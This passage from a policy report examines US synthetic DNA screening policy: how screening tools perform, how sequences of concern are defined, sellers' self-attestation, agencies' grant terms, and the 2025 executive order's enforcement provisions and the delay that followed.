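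The tools can do much better than that on clear cases. Laird and colleagues report results for six of them on NIST's test set of 999 fragments, about half from regulated pathogens and half from harmless bacteria and viruses. Every tool found at least 95 percent of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97 percent of the whole set correctly. Together, the six tools raised 33 false alarms in 3,000 checks of harmless fragments. Just over half came from *E. coli* K-12, a harmless strain widely used in laboratories that has close relatives on the export list. However, NIST deliberately chose unambiguous fragments, and real orders include many more borderline genes.

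The opposite complaint is that lists of organisms are too short. HHS argued in 2023 that regulated pathogens and toxins are not the only danger, since unlisted organisms can also carry genes that cause disease, and someone could put those genes into a harmless microbe. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* adds that AI now helps people design sequences that appear on no list. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 paper, argues that missing dangerous sequences is a more critical problem than false alarms, and that screening should look at what a sequence does.

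OSTP planned to address this with the wider definition due in October 2026, but that would have multiplied the work. In *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening*, Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) ran 141,651 publicly available synthetic sequences through one screening tool, UltraSEQ. With a 50-nucleotide window, about 1.7 percent of the sequences matched regulated agents. Adding sequences of concern from all other organisms brought in a further 7.8 percent, about 4.5 times as many. Shortening the window from 200 nucleotides to 50 had a much smaller effect, moving only about 2 percent of the "no risk" sequences (roughly 2,600) out of that category.

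These numbers come from a single tool, developed by Battelle, a research organization that employs most of the study's authors. The sequences came from a public database rather than from customers' orders, although Gemler and colleagues say real orders gave a similar breakdown. Even so, the gap between the two effects is large enough to suggest that the wider definition, the part OSTP specified least precisely, would have been the expensive part of the change.

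Godbold and colleagues propose a way to widen the definition without creating too many flags for providers. They would treat a sequence from a bacterium or other non-viral organism as a sequence of concern only if it closely matches one that published research has shown to cause harm, whether or not the source organism is on a list. The definition would then cover harmful genes from unregulated organisms and exclude the thousands of ordinary genes in regulated ones. It would also exclude genes of unknown function, which make up about 40 to 60 percent of all predicted genes. They argue that a provider "cannot know something that isn't known" and so has no grounds for refusing such a gene.

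OSTP's planned definition was already close to this. HHS had explained that a sequence is "known to contribute" to disease if published experiments have verified that it has a direct and harmful effect on a host, or if it resembles a sequence with such an effect. Godbold and colleagues praised this wording but wanted it to also require positive evidence that the gene itself causes harm. Researchers often study a gene by disabling it and watching whether the microbe becomes less dangerous. But disabling a gene that a bacterium needs to feed itself also makes it less dangerous, so the experiment may only show that the gene keeps the bacterium alive. Laird and colleagues found a practical example in NIST's own test set, which labelled a gene as a "virulence factor" although one tool had cleared it as ordinary metabolism.

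The proposal's weak point is that it relies on published research, which is uneven. Scientists have studied the anthrax bacterium so thoroughly that its genome probably holds few surprises. But *Legionella pneumophila*, which causes Legionnaires' disease, uses about 300 genes to manipulate its host, and researchers know the function of fewer than half. Godbold and colleagues acknowledge that databases always lag behind research and that many pathogens have not been studied at all. The best reply is that a gene nobody understands is also hard to misuse deliberately. That is persuasive for now, but it will become less so if AI tools get good at predicting what unknown genes do.

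The proposal has unusually broad support. Its 23 authors include staff of NIST, the DNA provider Twist Bioscience and several developers of screening tools, as well as Kevin Esvelt, who helped run the 2024 test with disguised influenza orders. They still want governments to draw up a standard list of sequences of concern, and they leave open who should maintain it and who should have access.

A company cannot tell from a principle alone what to do with a particular gene, and different companies can apply the same words differently. *ADAPT*, a 2026 paper on detecting AI-enabled threats, argues that governments cannot enforce anything beyond lists of organisms until somebody supplies a workable definition. The most serious attempt comes from the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which grew out of an IGSC working group and brings together DNA providers, tool developers, policymakers and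 scientists. The consortium began by running 1.1 million sequences through four screening tools (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026, *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*).

The tools agreed on whether to flag 80.5 percent of the sequences and contradicted one another on 4.4 percent. For most of the rest, there was too little evidence to decide. The tools agreed on only 52.8 percent of the sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. The consortium's members then negotiated written rules for the disputed cases, citing the scientific literature for each proposal. One rule says that tools should not flag ribosomal RNA genes. The first version, finished in September 2025, cut the number of disputed sequences by 44.3 percent for regulated viruses and by 10.7 percent for the whole collection. The developers updated their tools to match the rules.

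The consortium started with viruses that could cause a human pandemic, regulated toxins, and some classes of harmless genes. That was a sensible order, but it left the harder part of OSTP's plan for later. When Alexanian and colleagues published their results in June 2026, four months before the wider definition was due to take effect, the consortium still had work on dangerous pathogens that no government regulates on its task list for the year.

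## How sellers attested and how research funders applied the 2024 Framework

A federally funded customer saw only a company's attestation, its own statement that it followed the 2024 Framework, regardless of which sequences the company chose to flag. The laboratory had to buy from a seller that had made this statement, but neither the laboratory nor its funder had to check whether it was true.

### What an attestation had to contain

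In April 2024 OSTP asked sellers for little more than a statement that they followed each of the Framework's criteria. A seller could post the statement on a public web page or send it to both the federally funded customer and the agency funding that customer. Posting it was simpler for a seller with many customers, since one page served them all.

Under details OSTP added in September 2024, someone with authority to answer for the company had to sign the attestation and give a point of contact. The company had to update the attestation by 1 January each year, or sooner if the contact changed. It also had to promise to give notice within 72 hours if it stopped following the Framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) quotes the wording, which required notice to the customers and agencies "to which they previously submitted an attestation". Read literally,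 that left out a laboratory that had only seen the attestation on the company's website.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drafted a standard form that would have closed this gap. A company signing it would have promised to announce the change on a public website as well as notify customers and agencies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, CDC needed approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect a standard set of information from the public. CDC published the proposal on 24 July 2024 and took comments until 23 September, according to the Federal Register's *Compliance Attestation Statement for the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). It then sent the form to OMB, according to CDC's *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review*. The draft in the review file has a blank where an approved form would have its OMB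 control number.

On the short form, a seller enters its name, address, website, type of organization and the details of two contacts. The person signing attests, "to the best of my knowledge", that the organization adheres to the Framework and carries out its main duties. Companies that sell DNA attest to five duties, and companies that sell synthesizers attest to four because they did not yet have to screen sequences. The seller does not have to name its screening software, describe its staff or supply any results. CDC regarded an incomplete form as non-compliant, but companies could write their own statement instead.

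Many companies could also copy a sample attestation from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), which had adapted it from a University of California form. Unlike CDC's draft, the sample has the signer acknowledge that buyers "are relying on this attestation" before they purchase. That wording may have given a buyer some protection, because someone who sues over a false statement usually has to show that they relied on it.

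### What companies published

Twist Bioscience, a large DNA provider, followed OSTP's rules closely. In a short letter that its chief executive, Emily Leproust, signed on 16 October 2024, Twist Bioscience (2024) attested to "all requirements" of the Framework, listed its main practices, gave an email address for questions and promised notice within 72 hours. The only outside certification the company cited in the letter was for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security.

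Other statements were looser. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is three sentences long and includes the company's promise to update it "promptly". It has no signature, date or contact, but the company may have written it before OSTP asked for those details. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron promised to update its attestation "as soon as possible" if it stopped complying, and based the attestation on the 2023 order, which President Trump has since revoked. Eurofins Genomics gave the wrong date for that order. Biosynthesis answered the question of whether it followed the rules with "Yes, we do!" and attributed the rules to a "US Department of Health and Human Resources", which does not exist.

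Errors like these suggest that nobody was checking the statements, even for obvious faults. They are poor evidence about the quality of a company's screening, which may have been excellent.

A few companies disclosed more than OSTP required. In July 2025, two months after the White House ordered a replacement for the Framework, CATALOG's *Bio Security Attestation* (2025) still affirmed that the company met the September 2024 version. CATALOG, which develops ways to store data in DNA, also named its screening software and the software's version, so a customer could at least look up how well it performed.

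Laboratories found attesting sellers through a list that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security kept on a website called *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. The site also had a table for comparing companies. In January 2025, EBRC called such a list "critical" because customers and their institutions needed a way to show that they were following the rule. CDC had written that it wanted contact details on its form so that the government could file and log the statements, but neither CDC nor OSTP appears to have published a register or count of them.

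CDC estimated in July 2024 that 60 providers and manufacturers would fill in the attestation form each year. This is the closest thing to an official number, but it is weak evidence of how many companies did attest. CDC made the forecast to calculate the paperwork burden, before most companies had attested.

No public survey shows how many attesting companies kept their word. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate by experts that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. The estimate covers orders rather than companies, and it does not separate sellers that had attested from those that had not. Some of the unscreened orders may have gone to companies with no federally funded customers, which had no reason to attest.

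### How the starting date moved

The purchasing rule was originally due to apply to laboratories from 26 October 2024, 180 days after OSTP released the Framework, but it was postponed by six months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP releases the Framework |
| September 2024 | OSTP revises it and gives laboratories until April 2025 |
| 26 October 2024 | Original date for the purchasing rule |
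| 22 November 2024 | Department of Energy issues its terms, to apply within 30 days |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order |
| 26 April 2025 | New date for the purchasing rule |
| 5 May 2025 | The 2025 order calls for a revised or replacement Framework |

OSTP gave no reason when it announced the grace period, but the late paperwork was probably part of it. OSTP didn't settle the rules on signatures, contacts and yearly updates until September, and comments on the standard form closed on September 23. Under the original date, companies would have had a few weeks to produce attestations that met the new rules, and laboratories would have had to find out which of their suppliers had done so.

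The grace period covered "federally funded researchers and institutions", so the agencies that funded them still had to set their terms by October 2024, and the White House reported that they had. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its answers to common questions, told laboratories that agencies would release their requirements by 26 April 2025, the day customers had to start complying. Under that schedule, a purchasing office could have learned the terms on the day they took effect.

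University websites show some of the resulting confusion. Northwestern's *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* gives 26 October 2024 as the starting date and mentions the grace period in a note further down. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* gives both 26 April and 29 April 2025. Universities had little time to sort this out, because President Trump signed the 2025 order nine days after 26 April.

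### The terms that funding agencies wrote

Each funder had to write the purchasing rule into its own grants, and the Department of Energy publicly went further than most. Its *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a notice to the officials who manage its grants, took effect on 22 November 2024. The notice covered new funding announcements and new awards for life-science research or technical assistance to such research, but not grants the department had already made.

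The department told its officials to apply the rule within 30 days to any work involving synthetic nucleic acids of 200 nucleotides or more, and by 13 October 2026 to work involving those of 50 or more. Its researchers therefore faced the rule about four months before OSTP's grace period ended. The department seems to have turned the Framework's two screening windows into minimum lengths for the products the rule covered. The clause recipients signed sets no minimum length, so a cautious laboratory would have followed it for every order.

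Under that clause, recipients had to buy synthetic nucleic acids and synthesizers from sellers "that attest to implementing" the Framework. The 2023 order had told agencies to require purchases from sellers that *adhere* to the Framework, but OSTP had already changed this to attestation in the Framework itself. A laboratory's compliance therefore depended on whether the seller had attested, regardless of whether the seller actually screened orders.

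As OSTP had, the clause let sellers either publish a statement or send a signed one directly to the department's grants officer and the recipient making the purchase. The main recipient of a grant also had to write the requirement into every subaward that might involve buying DNA or a synthesizer.

On the same day, the Department of Energy sent a parallel letter to its contracting officers with a new standard clause, numbered DOE-H-2088. Contractors run most of the department's national laboratories, so a grant term alone would not have applied to them.

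NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research, also referred to the Framework in a public document. In May 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited that document and the Department of Energy's as confirmation that agencies had set the funding requirement. It cited nothing from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense or the Department of Agriculture, though its *Customers* (2025) had listed all three in April among the agencies that would apply the rule. Those three agencies may have added the requirement to individual awards without announcing it, but their grantees had no public notice comparable to the Department of Energy's to consult.

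### What a laboratory had to check

The rule applied to federally funded life-science research, including research abroad. A foreign laboratory with a US grant had to choose its DNA supplier in the same way as a grantee in the United States.

OSTP was unclear about which purchases the Framework covered. One passage required funders to cover purchases of synthetic nucleic acids in general, but another limited the Framework to research that involved buying nucleic acids "containing any synthetic SOC" (sequence of concern). The narrower reading would have exempted most orders, but researchers often cannot tell whether a gene contains such a sequence until somebody screens it. The Department of Energy avoided the problem by leaving the limit out of its clause.

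According to the Johns Hopkins center, a buyer could check a seller by looking for the attestation on the company's website or asking the company for a copy. OSTP did not tell buyers to examine the company's screening, and few purchasing offices could have done so. Neither OSTP nor the Department of Energy's notice required buyers to keep records. A careful purchasing office would still have saved a dated copy of each attestation, because a web page can change and the office might later have to show what it had seen.

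Rutgers made each project's lead researcher responsible for following the rule. It told researchers to ask their funding agencies which sellers had attested, and it required every supplier to pass its own vendor review. It also strongly recommended buying from members of the IGSC, the industry group, and avoiding companies named in the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at certain Chinese biotechnology firms. Neither precaution replaced the federal check, since an IGSC member that had not attested did not qualify as a supplier under the Department of Energy's clause. Purchasers at California's two public university systems could face further state requirements.

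When the rule was due to start, nobody had explained how it applied when a laboratory mixed federal and private money, or when one person ordered DNA on another's behalf. Agencies could also treat existing grants differently from new ones. The Johns Hopkins center expected agencies to clarify these points on or after 26 April 2025. Until then, it advised institutions with any federal life-science funding to buy all their synthetic DNA from attesting sellers, regardless of who was paying. If many institutions took that advice, the rule affected more purchases than it legally covered.

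### What survived the revocation, and what a false statement could cost

The Department of Energy's terms still applied after the 2023 order that prompted them was revoked. The department's notice cites that order as background, but the department issued the notice under the authority of its own procurement executives, and it stays in force "until superseded or canceled". Revoking the order did not supersede or cancel the notice, so a recipient that had accepted the clause was still bound by it.

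The Framework's status was less clear from the government's website. After May 2025, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* described the funding requirement in the past tense and said the page would be updated once a new framework was available, but it did not say whether to keep following the old one. A researcher could reasonably have concluded that the rule had lapsed, even though a clause in their grant still required them to use a supplier that had attested.

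OSTP set no penalty for a false attestation, and neither did the Department of Energy in its notice. The only warning on CDC's draft form is about leaving parts of it blank. A company that stopped following the Framework would lose its federally funded customers, at least for new orders, if it admitted this, but would lose nothing if it kept quiet and no one found out.

Under general law, knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime, and a customer who relied on a false statement might sue. Either case would have been hard to prove because OSTP had written most of the duties loosely, and a person who signs "to the best of my knowledge" does not promise that the software works. Until NIST's test became available in 2025, companies also had no standard way to measure their own screening, so an honest executive could sign an inaccurate attestation.

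### The argument over self-attestation

The strongest argument for self-attestation is that the government could start using it immediately. CDC estimated that the form would take each company 20 minutes a year and the whole industry 20 hours. The government did not have to create an inspectorate, ask Congress for money or persuade companies to open their files. EBRC had found that no federal agency could yet verify screening, so the alternative was no purchasing rule.

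An attestation can also change behaviour even without inspections. A chief executive who has to sign a public statement has a reason to ask staff whether it is true. A company that had never thought about screening would have had to read the Framework or decide to ignore it. How often this happened is unknown.

Critics answer that the companies with the weakest screening are the most likely to sign carelessly. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that self-attestation "permitted dangerous gaps" in screening. ARI wanted independent assessors to audit companies and test how they handle suspicious sequences and customers. AEI similarly complains that the industry has no formal oversight to ensure that screening is rigorous enough and keeps up with AI-designed sequences. Independent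 purchasing tests support the critics, finding that even members of an industry group committed to screening could supply dangerous sequences.

Self-attestation also left the old cost problem in place. A seller could attest that it screened, skimp on the screening and keep its federal customers, so the rule gave it no more reason to screen well than it had before.

After the 2025 order, Rebecca Mackelprang, EBRC's director for security programs, proposed the most detailed compromise (Mackelprang, 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*). By January 2026, or April at the latest, federally funded laboratories would buy only from providers that had passed an outside test of their sequence screening. A signed declaration would still be enough for customer checks, reports to the FBI, record-keeping and data security.

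Her reason for the split was that an assessor can judge a company only against a defined, measurable standard. Sequence screening had such a standard by June 2025, at least for clear-cut cases, because companies broadly accepted the pass and fail marks for NIST's test set. The other duties lacked one. For example, providers differed widely over which orders to report, and the documents customers used to prove their legitimacy varied so much that no one had agreed on what was sufficient. Mackelprang thought NIST and the industry could have a comparable test of customer screening ready in 12 to 18 months, given enough money and attention.

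Mackelprang acknowledged that proficiency tests have limits. The provider knows it is being tested, runs the sequences through its software and sends back the results. A good score shows that the company can catch a dangerous sequence, but not whether it screens every real order or what its staff do after the software raises a flag. An audit can cover all the duties, and she judged that the cost would not generally be prohibitive, but the auditor depends on the company's own policies and records. Undercover orders come closest to real conditions, but they require believable customers, addresses and payment methods, and an understanding with the FBI in case a provider correctly reports the buyer.

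ARI and Mackelprang both wanted outsiders to test providers, but they disagreed, mainly about when to start. ARI wanted the revised framework to include audits and tests of customer screening, while Mackelprang would have waited for standards first. Her caution makes sense if a badly designed audit would only produce arguments about what the rules meant. But waiting would have left customer screening unverified for at least another year, and the decision to ship an order that the software has flagged depends on that screening.

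By mid-2025 it was hard to defend relying on attestation alone for sequence screening. When OSTP released the Framework in April 2024, there was a good reason to do so because nobody could test the screening, but NIST's work had since made testing possible.

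## The May 2025 executive order on biological research

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), lists the 2024 Framework among "inadequate policies that rely on self-reporting". In the order, Trump gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the Framework and told agencies to write much heavier penalties into their research grants.

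### Why an order on pathogen research covered DNA

Most of the order concerns federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. Trump directed OSTP to write guidance for ending federal funding of such work in China and other countries with weak oversight, and suspending it in the United States until a new policy was ready. He also gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace a separate 2024 policy on risky pathogen research. That policy was due to take effect on 6 May, the day after he signed the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

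The opening section gives the reasons for the order but does not mention synthetic DNA, and the order never mentions AI. The White House makes the connection to synthetic DNA in the fact sheet, where it faults both the pathogen policy and the DNA Framework for relying on self-reporting. Researchers had judged whether their own experiments were risky, and DNA companies had vouched for their own screening.

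Gain-of-function research and DNA synthesis screening are also linked in laboratory practice, although the White House did not make this argument. The order lists seven outcomes that can make research "dangerous gain-of-function", and one is recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. Scientists who rebuild a lost virus, such as the 1918 influenza virus, usually start from synthetic DNA, so screening DNA orders can reveal an experiment that nobody declared.

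In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, published that week, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) praised some of the order's measures against misuse but warned that the order also threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

### Section 4(b), clause by clause

Trump dealt with DNA screening for federally funded research in a single paragraph, section 4(b). The director of OSTP, working with the national security adviser and the heads of relevant agencies, had to "revise or replace" the Framework within 90 days, by 3 August 2025. OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. Nobody outside government could have sued over the delay, because section 9 rules out any right that a private party could enforce in court.

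The next clause required the new version to take "a commonsense approach" and "effectively encourage" providers to adopt screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Trump did not define "commonsense". The other three adjectives come from Biden's 2023 order, which Epstein and colleagues quote and which used nearly the same sentence. OSTP had answered the earlier call for "verifiable" screening with a signed statement from the seller, so repeating the word did not guarantee a stricter test. OSTP was still only to encourage providers, because the president had no new power to compel them.

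Under the order's compulsory clause, every agency that pays for research in the life sciences "shall ensure" that purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA go to providers or manufacturers that adhere to the new version of the Framework. This is firmer than the 2023 wording, under which agencies were to act "as appropriate". It may also be broader. The clause covers "procurement" without specifying whose, so an agency with its own laboratories could read it as covering their purchases as well as those of grant recipients. The clause does not name benchtop synthesizers, and it covers them only because it refers to "manufacturers", the term OSTP had used in 2024 for companies that sell the machines.

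In 2024 OSTP let laboratories rely on a seller's attestation, even if it was false. Read literally, the word "adhere" in Trump's order puts the risk of a false attestation back on the buyer, unless OSTP gives buyers a reliable way to tell which sellers adhere.

Section 4(b) also requires the updated Framework to incorporate the enforcement terms in section 7 and to be reviewed and revised "at least every 4 years, or as appropriate".

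### The enforcement terms

In section 7, Trump told HHS and other relevant agencies to put four terms into every life-science research contract and grant. The terms were meant mainly for gain-of-function research, and they refer to violations of "this order" and of agency regulations. Because a DNA screening framework is neither an order nor a regulation, section 4(b) had to add the terms to it separately. They could not apply to DNA purchases under the updated Framework until OSTP had written it.

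#### Payment and the False Claims Act

Under the first term, recipients agree that their compliance "in all respects" is material to the government's decisions about paying them. The wording about materiality comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to submit one, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty of more than $10,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" excludes honest mistakes but includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a university cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts.

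A request for grant money can count as false if the recipient hides that it has broken a condition of the grant. But the breach must be material, which the act defines as naturally tending to influence the government's decision to pay, or being capable of influencing it. This requirement stops the government from treating every minor lapse, such as a late form, as fraud. Defendants often argue that the rule they broke was too minor to affect payment, but a recipient that has accepted the term required by Trump's order has largely given up that argument in advance.

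The concession does not fully settle whether the rule is material to payment. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a rule does not become material merely because the government labels it a condition of payment. Courts also consider how the government responds to violations. If an agency knows that laboratories are buying from sellers that do not screen and keeps paying those laboratories, a court may conclude that the rule did not matter to payment. The strength of the term therefore depends on whether agencies act on the violations they discover.

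The act also allows private people to sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually between 15 and 30 percent. A laboratory employee could sue, and so could a DNA company that had lost business to a rival that skipped screening. This adds considerably to the enforcement of a rule that has no inspectors. However, many public universities have some protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that private people cannot use the act to sue a state or its agencies.

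#### Certification, institutions and the five-year ban

The second term requires recipients to certify that they do not run, take part in or fund certain risky research that fails to comply with the order and the policies made under it. In the phrase "dangerous gain-of-function research or other life-science research in foreign countries", the words "in foreign countries" could apply to both kinds of research or only to the second. Under either reading, recipients certify nothing directly about where they buy DNA, and a purchase would matter only if it was part of research that the certification covers. A false certification is itself a false statement to the government, which makes a case under the False Claims Act easier to prove.

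Under the third term, an agency may treat a violation by a grant recipient as a violation by the recipient's employer or institution. Universities are already the legal recipients of most research grants, so they could rarely have escaped all responsibility even without this term. But the term makes it harder for a university to argue that one researcher ignored its instructions and should bear the consequences alone.

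The last term sets the penalties. A recipient, employer or institution "found to be in violation" may immediately lose its ongoing federal funding and be ineligible for life-science grants from HHS and other relevant agencies for up to five years. The ban covers only life-science grants, but the text does not limit revocation to them. Trump did not say who would decide whether a violation had occurred, what evidence they would need, or whether an institution could appeal. He told agencies to apply all four terms "consistent with existing laws and regulations", so the usual procedures for ending a grant would presumably apply.

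The White House repeated the ban of up to five years in its 2026 policy on gain-of-function research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on scientists' reactions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative found the same ban in the 2026 Policy on DNA screening.

### A $400 gene under the new terms

Suppose a replacement framework is in force and a private university has accepted all four terms in a $2 million NIH grant. A postdoctoral researcher who needs a gene quickly orders it for $400 from a company that does not screen orders. The university's purchasing office notices that the company does not follow the framework but approves the order, and the university charges the cost to the grant.

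The university has now asked for federal money while knowing it had broken a condition it agreed was material. The government, or a colleague who saw the emails, could sue under the False Claims Act. If the court counted only the price of the gene as the government's loss, the university would owe $1,200 plus the penalty for each false claim. The government might instead argue that it would have stopped paying if it had known. If the university had drawn another $500,000 from the grant by then, triple damages would come to $1.5 million.

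The larger figure has some precedent. In *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld damages based on the full amount of grant money NIH had paid after false statements about a training program at Cornell's medical college. But those statements misrepresented the program NIH was paying for, while one improper purchase in an otherwise honest project looks more like a $400 loss.

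NIH could also act without going to court. It could treat the researcher's purchase as the university's violation, revoke the university's current funding and bar it from life-science grants for up to five years. Laboratories that had nothing to do with the purchase could lose their funding. But the penalties are discretionary (each uses the word "may"), so NIH could instead just ask the university to retrain its purchasing staff.

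That discretion is probably necessary, since closing down a university's medical research over a $400 gene would be absurd, but it also makes the harshest penalty less believable for a first or minor offence. The terms are more likely to work by making universities cautious. A university lawyer who reads them has good reason to block purchases from unapproved sellers in the ordering system, including purchases made with private money, so that researchers cannot use those sellers by mistake.

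A university's purchasing office might instead check the company, find a signed statement that it follows the framework, and approve the order without knowing that the statement is a lie. If the university was not reckless, it should not be liable under the False Claims Act. The five-year ban, however, does not depend on what the university knew. If the rule is to buy from sellers that adhere to the framework, the university has broken it, and an agency could in theory impose the ban. That is unlikely, but a careful university would still want the government to publish a list of sellers it could rely on.

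The company in this version never accepted a grant, so none of the four terms binds it. It might still be liable under the False Claims Act for knowingly causing the university to submit a false claim. The government would have to prove that the company knew its statement was false and that the lie led to the payment. That would be difficult if the framework described duties as loosely as the 2024 version did.

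### The separate task for research without federal money

All of these penalties depend on a grant or contract. In section 5, Trump also gave OSTP 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to put in place a strategy for monitoring and restricting dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal funding, along with other life-science research that could have serious consequences for society. The strategy had to include "actions to achieve" comprehensive, scalable and verifiable DNA screening in "non-federally funded settings".

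Privately funded research generally falls outside federal biosafety policy unless it involves select agents, and the Congressional Research Service singled out the task as something that earlier policies had not covered. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, a 2026 paper, cites an estimate that 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The estimate does not cover how much synthetic DNA those laboratories buy, or how much of it already comes from companies that screen.

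The wording is more ambitious than in section 4(b), which told OSTP to encourage screening in federally funded research. For everyone else, OSTP had to "achieve" screening, with fewer powers. The White House could publish advice or use existing controls on exports and select agents, but it could not require a private company to screen a harmless-looking domestic purchase. If the strategy needed powers that the government lacked, the executive order required OSTP and the other officials to draft a legislative proposal by the same 180-day deadline.

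That proposal was to go to the president, who did not have to send it to Congress, and Congress would not have had to pass it. Section 5 therefore placed no duty on private laboratories or DNA companies. Epstein and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the strategy had not appeared. The 2026 gain-of-function policy has a similar limit. Huxiu reports that the government plans to manage the risks of privately funded research through new legislation, which Congress would have to pass.

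### What Trump kept and what he changed

Despite the fact sheet's criticism, Trump kept the 2024 Framework's basic mechanism of influencing sellers through the purchases of federally funded laboratories.

| | 2023 order and 2024 Framework | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason given | AI could make misuse easier | Existing policies relied on self-reporting |
| How the government applies pressure | Condition of federal research funding | The same |
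| How a seller shows that it complies | Attestation | Left to OSTP |
| Penalty for the buyer | The usual consequences of breaking a grant term | Loss of current funding, up to five years without life-science grants, and greater exposure under the False Claims Act |
| Technical work | Standards from NIST and tests from DHS | No agency named |
| Review | About every two years | At least every four years |
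| Research without federal money | Encouraged to follow the Framework | Strategy and any legislative proposal due in 180 days |

The law article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* concludes that the order "preserves the screening requirement and strengthens it". Trump did strengthen the penalties, but he asked for less on screening than Biden had, because he did not replace the technical tasks that the 2023 order had given OSTP, NIST and DHS. He also called for verifiable screening without assigning anyone to verify it.

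This omission mattered because the new penalties fall on buyers. A university that could lose five years of grants will take more care to choose a seller with the right paperwork. If that paperwork is only the seller's own attestation, a dishonest company benefits from the university's caution as much as an honest one. Heavier penalties could improve screening only if OSTP also found a better form of proof, and section 4(b) left that entirely to OSTP.

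### Whether the 2024 Framework still applied

Experts have disagreed about whether the order rescinded the existing Framework. Epstein and colleagues at the RAND Corporation write that Trump "rescinded" it. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says the Framework stayed in force until OSTP replaced it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that the order did not explicitly mention rescinding it.

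The order's text supports the view that the Framework stayed in force. Trump told OSTP to "revise or replace" it within 90 days, and OSTP could not have revised a document that no longer existed. The order does not revoke, rescind or suspend the Framework. In section 3(b), Trump called for suspending federally funded gain-of-function research at least until the new policy on it was complete, but section 4(b) has no equivalent for DNA screening. When he cancelled Biden's orders in January, he listed them one by one.

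HHS's public notices fit this reading. On its page about DNA screening, ASPR says only that agencies "will revise or replace" the Framework.

Some of the confusion may come from what happened to the pathogen policy. Two days after Trump signed the order, NIH rescinded the notice that would have put that policy into effect for its grantees, according to the Congressional Research Service, which records no similar step for DNA screening. The order used the phrase "revise or replace" for both policies, so a researcher who saw NIH rescind the notice for one could easily have assumed that the other had been dropped too.

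Some researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure even about the status of the voluntary 2023 HHS Guidance. Some thought the Framework had replaced the Guidance, so losing the Framework would leave them with neither. Formally, both remained in place, the Guidance as voluntary advice and the Framework as OSTP's policy.

However, between May 2025 and the replacement, no executive order required agencies to add the 2024 Framework's purchasing rule to new grants. Biden's instruction to do so had ended in January, and Trump's applied only to the *updated* Framework. Laboratories that had already accepted the rule were still bound by their grant terms, but new grants might not include it. Epstein and colleagues are therefore more accurate when they describe a "*de facto*" gap in US screening policy than when they call the Framework rescinded.

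The order also did not change the Framework's timetable, so on paper the stricter second stage took effect as planned on 13 October 2026, 23 days before the White House issued the 2026 Policy. A company that still claimed to follow the Framework during those three weeks was claiming to check every 50-nucleotide window of its orders.

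## The 18 months without a replacement, May 2025 to November 2026

OSTP had until 3 August 2025 to revise or replace the 2024 Framework. Outside groups sent OSTP detailed advice before that deadline, but the White House did not issue the new policy until 5 November 2026. In the meantime, laboratories and DNA sellers had to work with a policy that the White House had called inadequate but had not withdrawn. Neither OSTP nor the White House appears to have explained the delay publicly.

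### The advice OSTP received

EBRC, the consortium that had run NIST's workshops, sent its advice in June 2025. Mackelprang, who compiled it, wanted outside tests of sequence screening by January 2026. For the other duties, she proposed signed declarations until they could be measured. Many of her other proposals would make the duties clearer and easier to measure.

She wanted OSTP to clarify the definition of a sequence of concern immediately. For bacteria and fungi, OSTP would follow the proposal by Godbold and colleagues to count only genes with published evidence of harm. Within 18 months, OSTP would expand the definition beyond lists of regulated organisms to reflect how hazardous a sequence is. Until then, tests would leave out borderline genes, so a provider could not fail a test because of a sequence that experts classify differently.

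For customer screening, Mackelprang suggested that providers confirm each new customer's identity in at least one way, such as by email or telephone. Providers would also check the customer's name, country and institution against lists of people and organizations barred from such purchases, and repeat the check for any order placed more than three months after the last one. A customer who declared a sequence of concern and attached proof of legitimacy could skip the follow-up questions. This would speed up legitimate orders, but only if providers knew which documents to accept, so she asked NIST and the industry to write a guide to acceptable evidence within 12 months.

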